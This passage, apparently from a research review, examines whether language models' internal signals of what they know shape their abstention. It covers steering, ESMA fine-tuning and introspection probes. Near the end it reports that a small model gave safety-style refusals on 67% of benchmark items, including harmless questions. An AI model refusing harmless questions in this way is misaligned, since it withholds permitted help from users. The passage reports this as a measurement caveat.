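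This null result does not show that the link is weaker at 27B than at 2B. Che and Li found that single latents have little effect even in Gemma 2 2B when their values stay within the natural range. In another 27B model, Gemma 3 27B, a direction fitted to whole activations changed abstention by almost 60 points.

### Why steering corrected no answers

Roy and colleagues ran a different test on their seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the direction between the average states for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream just before the first answer token. They tried six strengths, three positive and three negative, and no wrong answer became right in any model at any strength.

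They infer that the direction may merely accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering one layer at one token is too crude. A simpler reason to expect few corrections is that steering adds the same vector to every question, while each answer depends on different information. If a model wavers among 30 possible birth years for a basketball player, the vector might encode that the answer is unreliable, but it could not supply the right year. At best, steering could help when the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it.

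Steering might well have made the models decline to answer, but Roy and colleagues scored only whether it corrected wrong answers, so they counted "I don't know" as a failure. Six of the seven models were also base models, which have not been trained to decline.

A correction rate of exactly zero is odd. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, and sampling again normally corrects a few wrong answers even without steering. Yet the rate stayed at zero when Roy and colleagues sampled answers instead of always taking the most likely token. The intervention may have damaged the output, or the scoring may have missed some corrections.

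Results differ when the measure is abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built 64 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the entity exists, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about the invented *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the differences between the paired states to get a direction. Adding this direction in some middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more questions, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. Random vectors had no effect.

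The effects of steering also depend on how researchers build the direction. Itai and colleagues got weaker effects from directions based on unmatched sets of questions. Their direction for missing knowledge also overlaps with directions for ambiguous and harmful requests, and steering with one affected the others. Their steering may therefore have partly changed a general tendency to decline that is not specific to knowledge.

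### Training a model to report what it knows

If the signal is present but unused, training might connect it to behaviour. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, using a method called ESMA. The model is given a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, is asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for answering the trivia question correctly and another if its yes or no matches whether its answer was correct. Without the point for correct answers, a model could score perfectly by answering every trivia question wrongly and always saying no.

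ESMA updates the model without computing gradients. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, shifts the original towards the changes that scored well, and repeats the process.

Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge by comparing how often a model says yes when its answer is right with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes when right}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes when wrong})$$

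$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, so a model that answers yes equally often in both cases scores zero. The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 models before and after ESMA. The shares in the middle rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Says yes when right | 58% → 58% | 23% → 71% | 48% → 81% |
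| Says yes when wrong | 50% → 23% | 15% → 31% | 24% → 47% |
| Accuracy | 42.9% → 41.9% | 35.7% → 51.2% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Self-knowledge rises with size before ESMA training, but afterwards all three models are at about the same level. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B also reached about 0.9, up from 0.04 and 0.20. The commercial models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without ESMA.

ESMA training made the 7B model better at telling the questions it got right from those it got wrong, but it also made the model more likely to claim it knew an answer. After training, the model claimed to know the answer to 47% of the questions it got wrong, about twice as many as before.

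The trained models' answers seem to contain about as much of the signal as a probe can read. A $d'$ of 0.94 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, and the confidence behind the yes-or-no answers reached roughly that value at all three sizes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on trivia in the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B. The two tests used different samples of questions, but one would expect this match if ESMA connected an existing signal to the output. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes gave the 1.5B model about three quarters of its gain.

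The skill partly carried over to a new format. Park and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, an instruction not used in training. They counted a response as a success if the model answered correctly or admitted ignorance on a question it had failed. The success rate rose from 52% to 65% at 1.5B, from 60% to 78% at 3B and from 60% to 67% at 7B.

Park and colleagues also taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The model's $d'$ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that familiar topics cannot explain this increase, since the events are invented. But the model had seen only about half of these questions during training, so recognising those might be enough to explain the increase.

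*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a broader reason for caution. Earlier researchers asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations, and treated success as a sign of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel matched that success with simple classifiers given only the input embeddings. When they trained the probe that produced the labels on shuffled data, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always picking the more common label. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

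An ESMA-trained model's reports could likewise reflect only how hard a question looks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier given only the question, and the same comparison here would show how much the reports add beyond such a classifier.

### Does size or post-training set the link?

Models may leave internal signals unused because the link between those signals and behaviour weakens as models grow. Ferrando and colleagues' steering had less effect on abstention in Gemma 2 9B than in 2B, Vicentino's single latent had no effect at 27B, and the largest Qwen3.5 model guesses more often than the smallest when it lacks an answer. Each result has another plausible cause, such as differences in the SAEs or in which questions the models missed.

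The other explanation is that post-training determines how closely a model's behavior follows its internal signals. This more easily explains the contrast between Bielik 11B and Gemma-4 12B, and the similar scores of the three Qwen2.5 models after ESMA. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know and when they abstain, also finds that a 24B Mistral model does not consistently beat a 9B Qwen3.5 model. The paper warns against counting every refusal as caution. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave safety-style refusals on 67% of the items, including harmless questions, so simply counting refusals would make this small model look unusually aware of its limits.

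Abstention rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they can fall even when the link between familiarity and abstention stays the same. Suppose a small and a large model follow the same rule, with familiarity in place of confidence, a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0. If a name has a familiarity of −1 in the small model, that model abstains 88% of the time. If the large model half recognises the name, with a familiarity of 0, it abstains 50% of the time.

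Measuring the slope directly would decide between the two explanations, because they predict different results. Researchers would give several sizes from one model family the same post-training, and also give copies of one size different post-training. They would then shift the signal by the same number of standard deviations in every model, keeping it within its natural range, and record how much abstention changes.

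| | Same post-training, larger model | Same size, different post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The link weakens with size | The slope falls | The slope changes little |
| Post-training sets the link | The slope stays about the same | The slope changes |

Both could be partly true, and the experiment would show which effect is larger. Park and colleagues come closest to the first column because they applied one method to three model sizes, but they measured what the models reported and did not intervene on the signal. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters, so they could not have detected a link that weakens only in much larger models.
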